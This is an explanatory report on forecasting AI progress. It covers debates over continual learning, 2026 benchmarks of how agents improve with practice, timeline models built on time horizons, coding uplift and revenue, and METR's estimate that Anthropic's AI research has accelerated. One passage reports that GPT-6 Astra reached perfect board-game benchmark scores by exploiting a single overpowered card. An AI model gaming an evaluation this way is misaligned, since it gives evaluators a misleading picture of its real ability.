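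Finally, a developer can train the model on the corrected letters, which changes its weights. The assistant then needs no reminder to write in the adviser's style, and it may acquire habits that she couldn't put into words. But 52 letters are very little training data, and training on them can damage the model's other abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Nobody can delete the old rule about figures from the weights as they could from a file. Each client also needs their own version of the model, or at least their own add-on weights, and someone has to pay to train and test every update.

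### Patel's case for a bottleneck

In a June 2025 essay, Patel argued that none of this came close to what employees do. He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools to clean up his podcast's transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He was impressed that the models rated 5 out of 10 at these jobs, but they stayed at 5. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked.

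Patel compared teaching a model to teaching someone the saxophone. A student tries once, makes a mistake and is sent away, and the next student has to learn from written notes about what went wrong. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way, however good the notes became. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, because models could do many of the separate tasks but couldn't build up the context that makes an employee useful.

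He would take an even bet on two dates. By 2028, AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing missing invoices by email. By 2032, it would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. For example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would. He expected AI to become much more valuable then, because copies of a model in different jobs could pool what they had learned.

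Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added that AI companies were paying for elaborate training in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such skills on the job. He accepted that it makes sense to teach common tools once for everybody, but argued that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist had told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, and an AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argued that a human assistant doesn't need a custom training programme for every such task, or a new one for each laboratory's slides.

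Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made a similar case in an October 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview titled "AGI is still a decade away". He listed continual learning among several abilities that agents lacked, along with reliable computer use, and expected the whole list to take about ten years. Memory was only one item on that list, so solving it would remove only part of the ten years. He also said that models have no equivalent of sleep, when people seem to turn the day's events into lasting knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, agreed with Patel that continual learning is important, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

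### Other ways to the same result

Lambert replied that Patel was describing a systems problem. He argued that language models won't learn the way people do and don't have to, just as aircraft don't have to flap their wings. He thought hardly anyone had given a model all the relevant material about their job. His newsletter came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which would already fit into some context windows, but he had never tried giving all of it to a model. He expected better management of this kind of material in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027. He conceded that this might not produce the intelligence and autonomy that people mean by superintelligence. His reply is therefore more convincing for ordinary office work than for the most demanding milestones.

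Mowshowitz thought much of Patel's trouble came from how he used the models. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggested giving the model past edits at the start of each session and explaining improvements in code comments, as programmers do for each other. Even the saxophone lessons seemed less hopeless to him if the teacher could send in the same student as often as needed, with tools and millions of words of notes. He also thought the comparison with employees was unfair, because people spend about one hour learning for every two they work, by an estimate he considered reasonable, and no company had yet put that much into training an AI for one job. He was inclined to bet on earlier dates than both of Patel's.

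Greenblatt questioned whether human learning is fundamentally different from how models learn. People seem to notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but they were improving at both. In mid-2025, agents also couldn't match what human programmers did in three hours, which was a more basic obstacle to most useful work and one that better memory wouldn't have fixed. He expected AI research to be fully automated before models learned as efficiently as the best people.

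Kokotajlo disagreed with Patel almost entirely about what automated research would achieve. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028, about four years before Patel's even-odds date, because he expected superhuman coders to arrive early that year and speed up the search for a solution. In December, Patel called the idea that automated researchers would solve the problem "super implausible". He said people had been working on it for most of a century, and he couldn't see how AI researchers without the basic learning abilities of children would solve it.

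If Kokotajlo is right that AI research can be automated before AI has human-like learning, the lack of such learning delays the broadest milestones only briefly. Cotra made the same assumption in 2022 when she dropped human-like learning from her requirements. But Patel argued in December that AI research can't be fully automated without human-like learning.

### What the tests of 2026 found

When Patel wrote, there was little data on how much agents improve with experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this in six kinds of work, from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks. In each, a system does a series of related jobs with patterns it can discover only by doing the jobs.

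In one series, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system may search the database up to 15 times per question and earns more if it uses fewer searches. Halfway through, the table names and some column formats change, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

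A strong model might do well here without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system a second time with no memory of the earlier jobs, and measured how much of the possible improvement the memory achieved:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because memory adds 15 of the 60 points it was missing. The largest gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its earlier work in the context window. The researchers tried more kinds of memory with GPT-5.4 than with any other model.

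| GPT-5.4's memory | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of the ten most relevant memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full record in the context window | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, which summarises older text | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| A "playbook" updated after each job | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes that the model rewrites at every turn | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues concluded that the plain record beats dedicated memory systems, but on these figures retrieval did equally well, and the uncertainty for the plain record is nine percentage points either way. The record was still clearly better than GPT-5.4's own notes. That fits the adviser's letters, where the edits contain patterns that a note-taker can miss. The researchers also found that systems often kept an early, wrong conclusion after feedback had contradicted it.

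The maximum score isn't a human score, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean that the system learned a quarter as well as a person. The series are also much shorter than six months of work, and no system in the test updated its weights.

Epoch AI's first results were worse. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on 1 July, models played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, up to 30 times. They could take notes, and only the last fifth of their games counted. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement. They kept making the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the possible decks, although the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. A guide containing an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, so the models made poor use of good notes as well as taking bad ones. A later guide with step-by-step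 instructions helped more.

Leading models began to benefit from practice on one game benchmark within about three months. Epoch AI's running record of the benchmark, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, compares a model's best score after eight practice games with its score without practice. At the end of July, practice either made no difference or lowered scores. By October, it added five objectives to Claude Opus 5.5's score in one setting, and two or three to the scores of other leading models. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. After Epoch AI banned the card, Astra still scored above the typical human player.

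The models still learned differently from people. A person can need dozens of games to master the game, but in Epoch AI's experiments models gained little more from 18 games than from ten. Outside auditors found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors also thought Epoch AI's set-up was holding the models back, and Epoch AI agreed that it probably doesn't show the most the models can learn.

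The clearest evidence for in-context learning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two kinds of memory in the same model. When Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, its best score was 62.7%. When the software preserved its internal reasoning and compacted longer conversations, it scored 99.9%, at a lower cost. With the better memory, Astra at its highest setting needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

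So a model can now work out something unfamiliar from less experience than a person needs, without any change to its weights. When the model used notes, most of its remaining errors came from what the notes left out. But these games have fixed rules and clear goals, and none takes six months to play.

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) covers longer work. Its 134 tasks, which include scientific problems, large software projects and office work, take human experts 57 hours on average. Agents worked on each for at least 12 hours, submitting attempts and getting feedback. Averaged over all tasks, their best score so far followed an S-shaped curve:

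score after t hours = ceiling ÷ (1 + (m ÷ t)^β)

Here m is the time an agent takes to reach half its ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of m = 2 hours and β = 1, an agent reaches 50% of its ceiling after 2 hours, 75% after 6 and 86% after 12. Most of the learning comes early, and more time doesn't raise the ceiling. Among leading models released since September 2025, the speed of learning doubled about every three months.

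*EdgeBench* measures real learning within one task. A best score can only rise, so repeated attempts would produce some improvement even if the agent learned nothing. But agents with one continuous run did better than agents that repeatedly started afresh, and longer context windows helped them retain more. *EdgeBench* doesn't test whether finishing one project makes an agent better at the next.

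### Changing the weights

Tests of notes and context windows can't show whether models could learn as people do if their weights kept changing. Three researchers discussed the practical difficulties of such learning with Patel (2026) in the September episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's Chinese news report on the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, evaluates a new version of its model every five hours and releases it if it has improved.

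Cursor's method improves a shared model, but O'Neill said that frequent small updates for a single company or job go wrong after a few hundred rounds. If the updates train the model to imitate examples, it starts to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra added that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, which is why developers keep starting again with new ones. The three expected the interval between new versions to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, and thought that continual learning would then be solved.

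Other researchers are working directly on forgetting. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October, introduces a phase in which a language model integrates new facts while limiting damage to its older knowledge, much as Karpathy had imagined. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though he also thinks language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence.

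The products companies have released to the public are more modest. *Meta's new AI wants to remember everything you tell it* (El Khyat, 2026) describes "active memory", a feature of Meta's Muse Wonder models that keeps useful information from earlier conversations. Such a feature could remember the adviser's rule about first names. But remembering facts about someone is easier than getting steadily better at their work, and no published test has followed an assistant doing that work for close to six months.

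### A threshold or a quantity?

Patel now expects superintelligence sooner, but he hasn't changed his view of what models lack. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote on 13 November that he expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years off, and that automated research would then quickly produce systems that match the best experts in every field. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still maintained that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and that a system like GPT-6 could not automate all white-collar work.

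Patel had thus accepted much the same route that he had called super implausible eleven months before. He moved his date without seeing continual learning solved, because he concluded that AI research could be automated without it. Neither Karpathy nor Lambert appears to have announced a comparable change of mind in 2026.

If human-like learning is a threshold, a milestone that requires it can't arrive until it and every other requirement are met. If two independent requirements each have an even chance of being met by 2030, the chance that both will be is only one in four. A reader's comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* quotes Kokotajlo as giving perhaps 8% a year to a breakthrough, such as online learning, that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. At that rate, it takes a little over eight years to reach an even chance of the breakthrough, so someone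 who thinks it is necessary would expect superhuman coders around the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo meant it as an additional way for superhuman coders to arrive early, so the 8% makes his expected date earlier.

If learning is a matter of degree, agents become more useful as their memory improves, and there's no single breakthrough to wait for. Patel himself had predicted in December 2025 that continual learning would develop gradually. He expected companies to release early versions in 2026 and human-level learning to take another five to ten years.

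The tests support the gradual view, at least over hours and days. Systems captured part of the available improvement rather than all or none, and in the board game they went from meeting no objectives to meeting several in a few months. The main reason for doubt is that the hardest part of the adviser's example, a feel for her taste built up over months, may require changes to the model's weights, and small weight updates still break down after a few hundred rounds. Notes and context windows could keep improving for years without solving that problem.

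The lack of lasting memory probably delays the forecast date for an Automated Coder only slightly, because programmers' work leaves a written record, tests provide quick feedback, and an AI company can retrain its models on its own projects. Patel already expected in June 2025 that text summaries would work better in software engineering than elsewhere. The delay is less clear for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because people may develop research taste over years of seeing which ideas worked. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) sets up a more direct test by having agents do a sequence of machine learning projects and measuring whether experience from earlier projects changes what they try and how well they do.

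AGI in the sense of matching experts at nearly all cognitive work does require learning on the job, since most experts have to do it. How long this delays AGI depends on how much automated AI researchers can speed up work on the problem. Suppose everything else is ready in 2029 and human-like learning would arrive in 2032 at the normal pace of research. If automated researchers triple that pace from 2029, the remaining three years of work take one, and AGI arrives in 2030. If they can't speed up this problem, perhaps because testing whether an agent has learned a job over six months takes six months, the date stays close to 2032.

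## How do forecasting models turn agent progress into dates?

The simplest way to turn agents' progress into a date is to choose the time horizon that a milestone requires, count the doublings needed to reach it, and multiply by the doubling time. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. If an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow about 1,700-fold, which is 10.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 43 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in late 2029. If it needs three working years and each doubling takes 5.5 months, the 12.3 doublings take 68 months, and the date is late 2031.

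Kokotajlo used the first pair of inputs in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and the second pair before it. Most of the 25-month difference comes from the faster pace. Both times, his median was more than a year earlier than the date calculated here, because his model, unlike this calculation, includes accelerating growth.

Here too, errors in the starting point matter much less than errors in the pace. METR found that correcting for errors in the human times would raise Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by about 9%, which brings the date forward by two weeks. Even doubling the horizon brings it forward by only four months. But a one-year horizon arrives in September 2028 if horizons keep doubling every 89 days, as METR measured for models released since 2024, and in May 2032 if they double every seven months.

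The pace may also change. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies won't be able to increase it as quickly. If the doubling time went from four months back to seven at the end of 2026, the one-year horizon would arrive in late 2031 instead of late 2029.

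The required horizon is harder to choose, partly because it depends on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's article, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks. An agent could therefore reach a one-year horizon on some tasks long before any company could do without its engineers.

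Kokotajlo argues that the required horizon could be low, because an Automated Coder may only need one long enough to reach "escape velocity", after which it improves so fast that its horizon always exceeds the length of its next task. In a comparison of their forecasts for the AI Futures Project, Lifland wrote that he didn't fully understand this reasoning. He guessed that their biggest difference outside the model's parameters was intuitive. Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents would lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while to Lifland progress felt slower.

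### From compute to coders to researchers

More detailed models start with the causes of horizon growth, which a straight-line trend leaves out: more computing power, more researchers and, increasingly, help from AI. According to the AI Futures Project, two models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, kept Cotra's method of estimating how much training a transformative system needs, but added the effect of automating AI research. They divided the research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them.

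The AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, also simulates this process. But it originally used METR's time horizons, instead of the human brain, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The forecaster chooses the required horizon and how horizons relate to effective compute, and the model simulates how long AI companies will take to reach that much effective compute.

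The simulation begins with coding. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. Programmers move to the tasks AI can't do yet, and these tasks limit the pace of the whole project, because extra code in one part barely makes up for missing code in another. Adding labour also has diminishing returns, so the equivalent of four times as many programmers makes coding only about twice as fast. Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, up to the limit of its computing power.

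In the second stage, AI automates research judgement, or taste. In the model, a top researcher gets about four times as much progress from the same experiments as a median one. AI's judgement improves with effective compute, and AI replaces researchers as its judgement surpasses theirs, starting with the weakest. The company's overall judgement therefore improves slowly at first, then faster once AI surpasses the best researchers.

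Feedback connects the two stages. More experiments and better judgement produce more efficient algorithms, which raise effective compute and make the next models better at both coding and research. But algorithms get harder to improve as the easy gains run out. Suppose that with each doubling in efficiency, the same research effort makes efficiency grow 29% more slowly. Growth still speeds up if the better models raise research effort by more than 41% with each doubling, and slows down if they raise it by less.

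In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made two corrections to this simulation. One added a delay before a company benefits from a better algorithm, because the company first has to train a new model with it. This made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely.

The other correction removed a form of double-counting. The group had calibrated the model as if AI weren't yet speeding up research, so they underestimated how fast effective compute was growing and therefore overestimated how much each gain in it lengthened time horizons. The simulation used this inflated effect and also included AI's help with research, so it predicted the Automated Coder too early.

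### 2028 or 2049

One of the model's 33 parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", matters more than most for the Automated Coder. It determines whether each doubling of the time horizon requires less effective compute than the last, the same amount or more. The horizon grows exponentially with effective compute if the value is 1, and superexponentially if it is below 1.

The table shows why this matters, using a simplified version in months. Every row starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, and the first doubling always takes four months.

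| Each further doubling takes | One working year needed | Three working years | 100 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | May 2028 | July 2028 | Late 2028 |
| The same time | September 2029 | March 2030 | Late 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | January 2032 | Mid-2033 | Spring 2040 |

In the top row, even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon exceeds any finite requirement by mid-2029. With this kind of growth, it makes little difference to the date whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year or a hundred years. In the bottom row, the same choice moves the date by eight years.

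The range is even wider in the full model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that this one parameter could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. This is partly because growth in computing power and staff slows after the next few years, so a milestone that AI companies narrowly miss during the fast years can arrive much later.

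METR's data favour exponential growth over a hyperbolic curve, but they don't determine the parameter. When Kwa wrote his note, METR's test had no task longer than 30 hours, far short of the horizons an Automated Coder might need. The data also can't show when growth might level off. METR explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so if one is fitted to the present data, a tiny change in the measurements could move its ceiling almost anywhere. A forecaster who chooses a value for this parameter is relying mostly on a theory about long tasks. METR's measurements don't determine whether the resulting date is 2028 or 2049, even though the date may appear to come from them.

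### A model without time horizons

Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to support such a sensitive parameter, so he built a model with only eight parameters that doesn't use them. It has two equations:

growth in software efficiency = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

In the first equation, L is the number of researchers, C is computing power, S is how efficiently the software uses that power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those has four times as many people when AI does 75% of the tasks, and a hundred times as many when AI does 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder.

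The second equation determines how much of the research AI can do. C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The larger v is, the faster automation increases as models improve.

A simple hand calculation from Kwa's assumptions comes close to his result. He estimated that in January 2026 AI could do 25 to 50% of the tasks, software was becoming five times as efficient each year, and computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year. Effective compute was therefore growing 13-fold a year. With a middle value for v, going from 37.5% of tasks, the midpoint of his range, to 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. At 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The full simulation, in which automation speeds up research while other growth slows after 2029, has a median in 2032.

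He made three cautious assumptions: time horizons don't grow superexponentially, AI never automates quite everything, and progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another. He also left out any separate gain from superhuman research taste. But he assumed that extra computing power keeps helping even when labour is scarce, which makes the date earlier.

The labour exponent in Kwa's model is small, perhaps 0.2, so a hundred times as many people per task raises research output only about 2.5-fold. The early dates therefore come in large part from growth in computing power, not from automation alone. This is also why the date barely depends on how Kwa divides research between labour and computing power.

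Two other parameters, β and v, matter more. With β at 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, the median is 2034. The parameter v determines how much effective compute has to grow for AI to go from doing half of the tasks to doing 73% of them. The median moves to 2036 only if this takes more than a 37-fold increase. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

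That conclusion is too strong for a model that he built in about 15 hours, mostly from educated guesses. He assumed that automation follows an S-shaped curve, with the last few per cent of tasks no harder than the curve implies. He couldn't check this against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. His milestone of 99% automation is also easier than it sounds, because a company that reached it in his model would still need its researchers. Without them, the last 1% of tasks would stop everything else. But his model provides a good argument that dates in the early 2030s don't require superexponential time horizons.

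### Measuring the speed-up directly

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project also reduced its reliance on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other "anchors", or ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies.

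They also published a simple version of the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the amount of uplift above 1. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, these estimates put the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

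| Change | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.25 | Early 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Required uplift of 100 | 6.6 | May 2029 |

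The last two rows show the main advantage over time horizons, which is that the date moves by only a year even if the required uplift is five times what Kokotajlo thought. He reduced the figure to 20 from 32, the full model's median, because companies can also use AI in ways that complete coding tasks less efficiently than people would.

The weakness is in the model's inputs. Changing the present uplift from 1.04 to 1.2 shifts the dates by nearly a year, because the amount above 1 becomes five times larger. Those two values are the ends of a range that METR measured and thought too low. The doubling time is no more certain. Kokotajlo derived 3.5 months from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, after adjusting for an unusually strong model, then lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that progress was slower. The two survey figures are also not directly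 comparable, since the first was a median and the second a geometric mean.

Coding uplift also isn't the same as faster research. METR (2026) uses a simple economic model to convert one into the other:

research uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive, and 20 times as much makes them about 4.5 times as productive. So when an Automated Coder arrives, research could still be several times slower than the increase in code would imply.

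A reader of the AI Futures Project's post raised the more basic objection that uplift doesn't show whether AI can work alone, since a company with no programmers gains nothing from AI that makes programmers faster. One of the authors replied that AI is gradually taking on more of the work and will eventually do all of it, so uplift can show how close AI is to that point. The reply is plausible for writing code to someone else's plan. But if programmers become fifty times faster and still have to decide what to build, uplift will pass any threshold while companies still need them.

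In its full model, the AI Futures Project handles this by assuming that AI can do every coding task at some finite level of capability. The model's automation curve therefore levels off at 105% rather than 100%. The present uplift and its growth rate determine where that level of capability is. As AI approaches it, uplift grows superexponentially because the few tasks that limited it disappear. This and faster research make the full model's dates somewhat earlier than the simple formula's. For Kokotajlo's uplift anchor, a reader quoted a median of October 2027 from the model's website, seven months before the formula's May 2028.

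### Revenue as a measure of ability

For the revenue anchor, the AI Futures Project relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, about as much as the leading models gain in a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading company will have when an Automated Coder arrives, and use this relationship to find the corresponding ECI score.

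Because the forecasters use capability rather than calendar time, they can account for a slowdown in data-centre construction or a speed-up from AI research. But they expect revenue growth itself to slow soon, so their median estimates of its current rate are five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold.

Forecasts that extrapolate revenue depend heavily on which company's growth they extend. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. If an Automated Coder arrives when the leading company's revenue reaches 30 times its present level, that would take 18 months at tenfold annual growth, 23 months at sixfold and 33 months at 3.4-fold. Both companies sell similar models, so the difference between 18 and 33 months is better evidence about their customers than about how soon AI can replace programmers.

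Several readers distrusted this anchor most. One pointed out that much of the year's revenue came from corporate trials and from computing deals financed by the sellers, which could keep growing without better AI. That growth would make the forecast too early. Another noted that competition between several companies with equally good models can push revenue down while capability rises, which would make the forecast too late. The forecasters acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and they adjust for these by judgement.

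### Are three methods three pieces of evidence?

The three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised the authors. Lifland and colleagues called the agreement "somewhat encouraging" about the robustness of their forecasts, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. He said he had guessed the parameters without doing the calculation in his head, and the methods had independently given basically the same answer.

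The three dates share many of the same assumptions. Each anchor determines only how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The same simulation then converts that amount into a date, using the same assumptions about computing power, hiring and feedback. If computing power grows more slowly than assumed, all three dates will be too early.

The three anchors also rely on overlapping evidence. Anthropic had the fastest revenue growth, its staff supplied the uplift surveys, and its models set several of the highest points on METR's chart. All three anchors therefore partly measure the rapid improvement of coding agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Companies pay for those agents largely because they speed up programmers, so revenue should follow uplift even if neither is a good guide to full automation.

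The same three people also chose every parameter. They acknowledge in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo had also lowered the required horizon in April because Opus 4.6 impressed him, and the same impression could easily have influenced his estimate of uplift.

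Averaging several estimates helps much less when they share errors. Suppose each of three methods typically misses by 12 months. If their errors were independent, the average of the three would typically miss by about 7 months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would miss by about 11 months. Methods that share errors also tend to agree with each other whether or not they are right.

The agreement among the three dates is fairly good evidence against a gross error in a single anchor, such as a required horizon that is a thousand times too long. The required horizon, uplift and revenue are separate guesses, and a badly mistaken one could have produced a date ten years from the others. The agreement provides almost no evidence about the assumptions that all three share.

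As a fourth comparison, Kokotajlo added that events had moved at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. He found this convergence interesting as well, but the group measures that pace partly by uplift, so the comparison overlaps with evidence he had already counted. A better test would have people set each anchor without seeing the other results, and would leave Anthropic's data out of at least one anchor.

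### From the model's date to a forecast

The forecasters adjust the model's output using their own judgment. Lifland moves his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for the chance that good training data is scarcer than the model implies. An earlier version of the group's model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone when his own median was 2030, and he now thinks his own date was better. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo made almost no adjustment.

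| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are within five months of each other, while the late ones differ by forty years. The three forecasters share a model and most of their evidence, so the gap comes from the parameters they choose and how much they trust the model. This disagreement within one team is a better guide to the uncertainty than the agreement among the anchors.

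All these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until August, the group's supplementary material implied that its forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but some of the group had been leaving those delays out. Part of any difference between the August dates and earlier ones may therefore come from clarifying this assumption rather than from new evidence.

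A forecast of when an Automated Coder will actually exist must also include the chance of a deliberate slowdown. For example, someone who accepts Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 but sees a 30% chance that governments or companies will delay the milestone past that date would put the chance of it arriving by then at 35%, not 50%. How far the median moves depends on how long the delay would last, and none of the three anchors helps estimate that.

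## Are agents already speeding up AI research?

Agents are probably already speeding up AI research at one leading company. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. This feedback could change a forecast more than any single gain in time horizon, because it shortens every remaining stage and may get stronger over time.

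### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a small team at Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered models that Anthropic had never released, and METR could date each one by the day most employees got access to it. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free tokens, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

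Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were now getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The result depends a lot on how METR analysed the scores.

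| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later growth look faster than it was. A single jump when Mythos Preview appeared can explain the data from public models alone, but that explanation is harder to defend once unreleased models are included, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

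METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

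Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could speed up other developers. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

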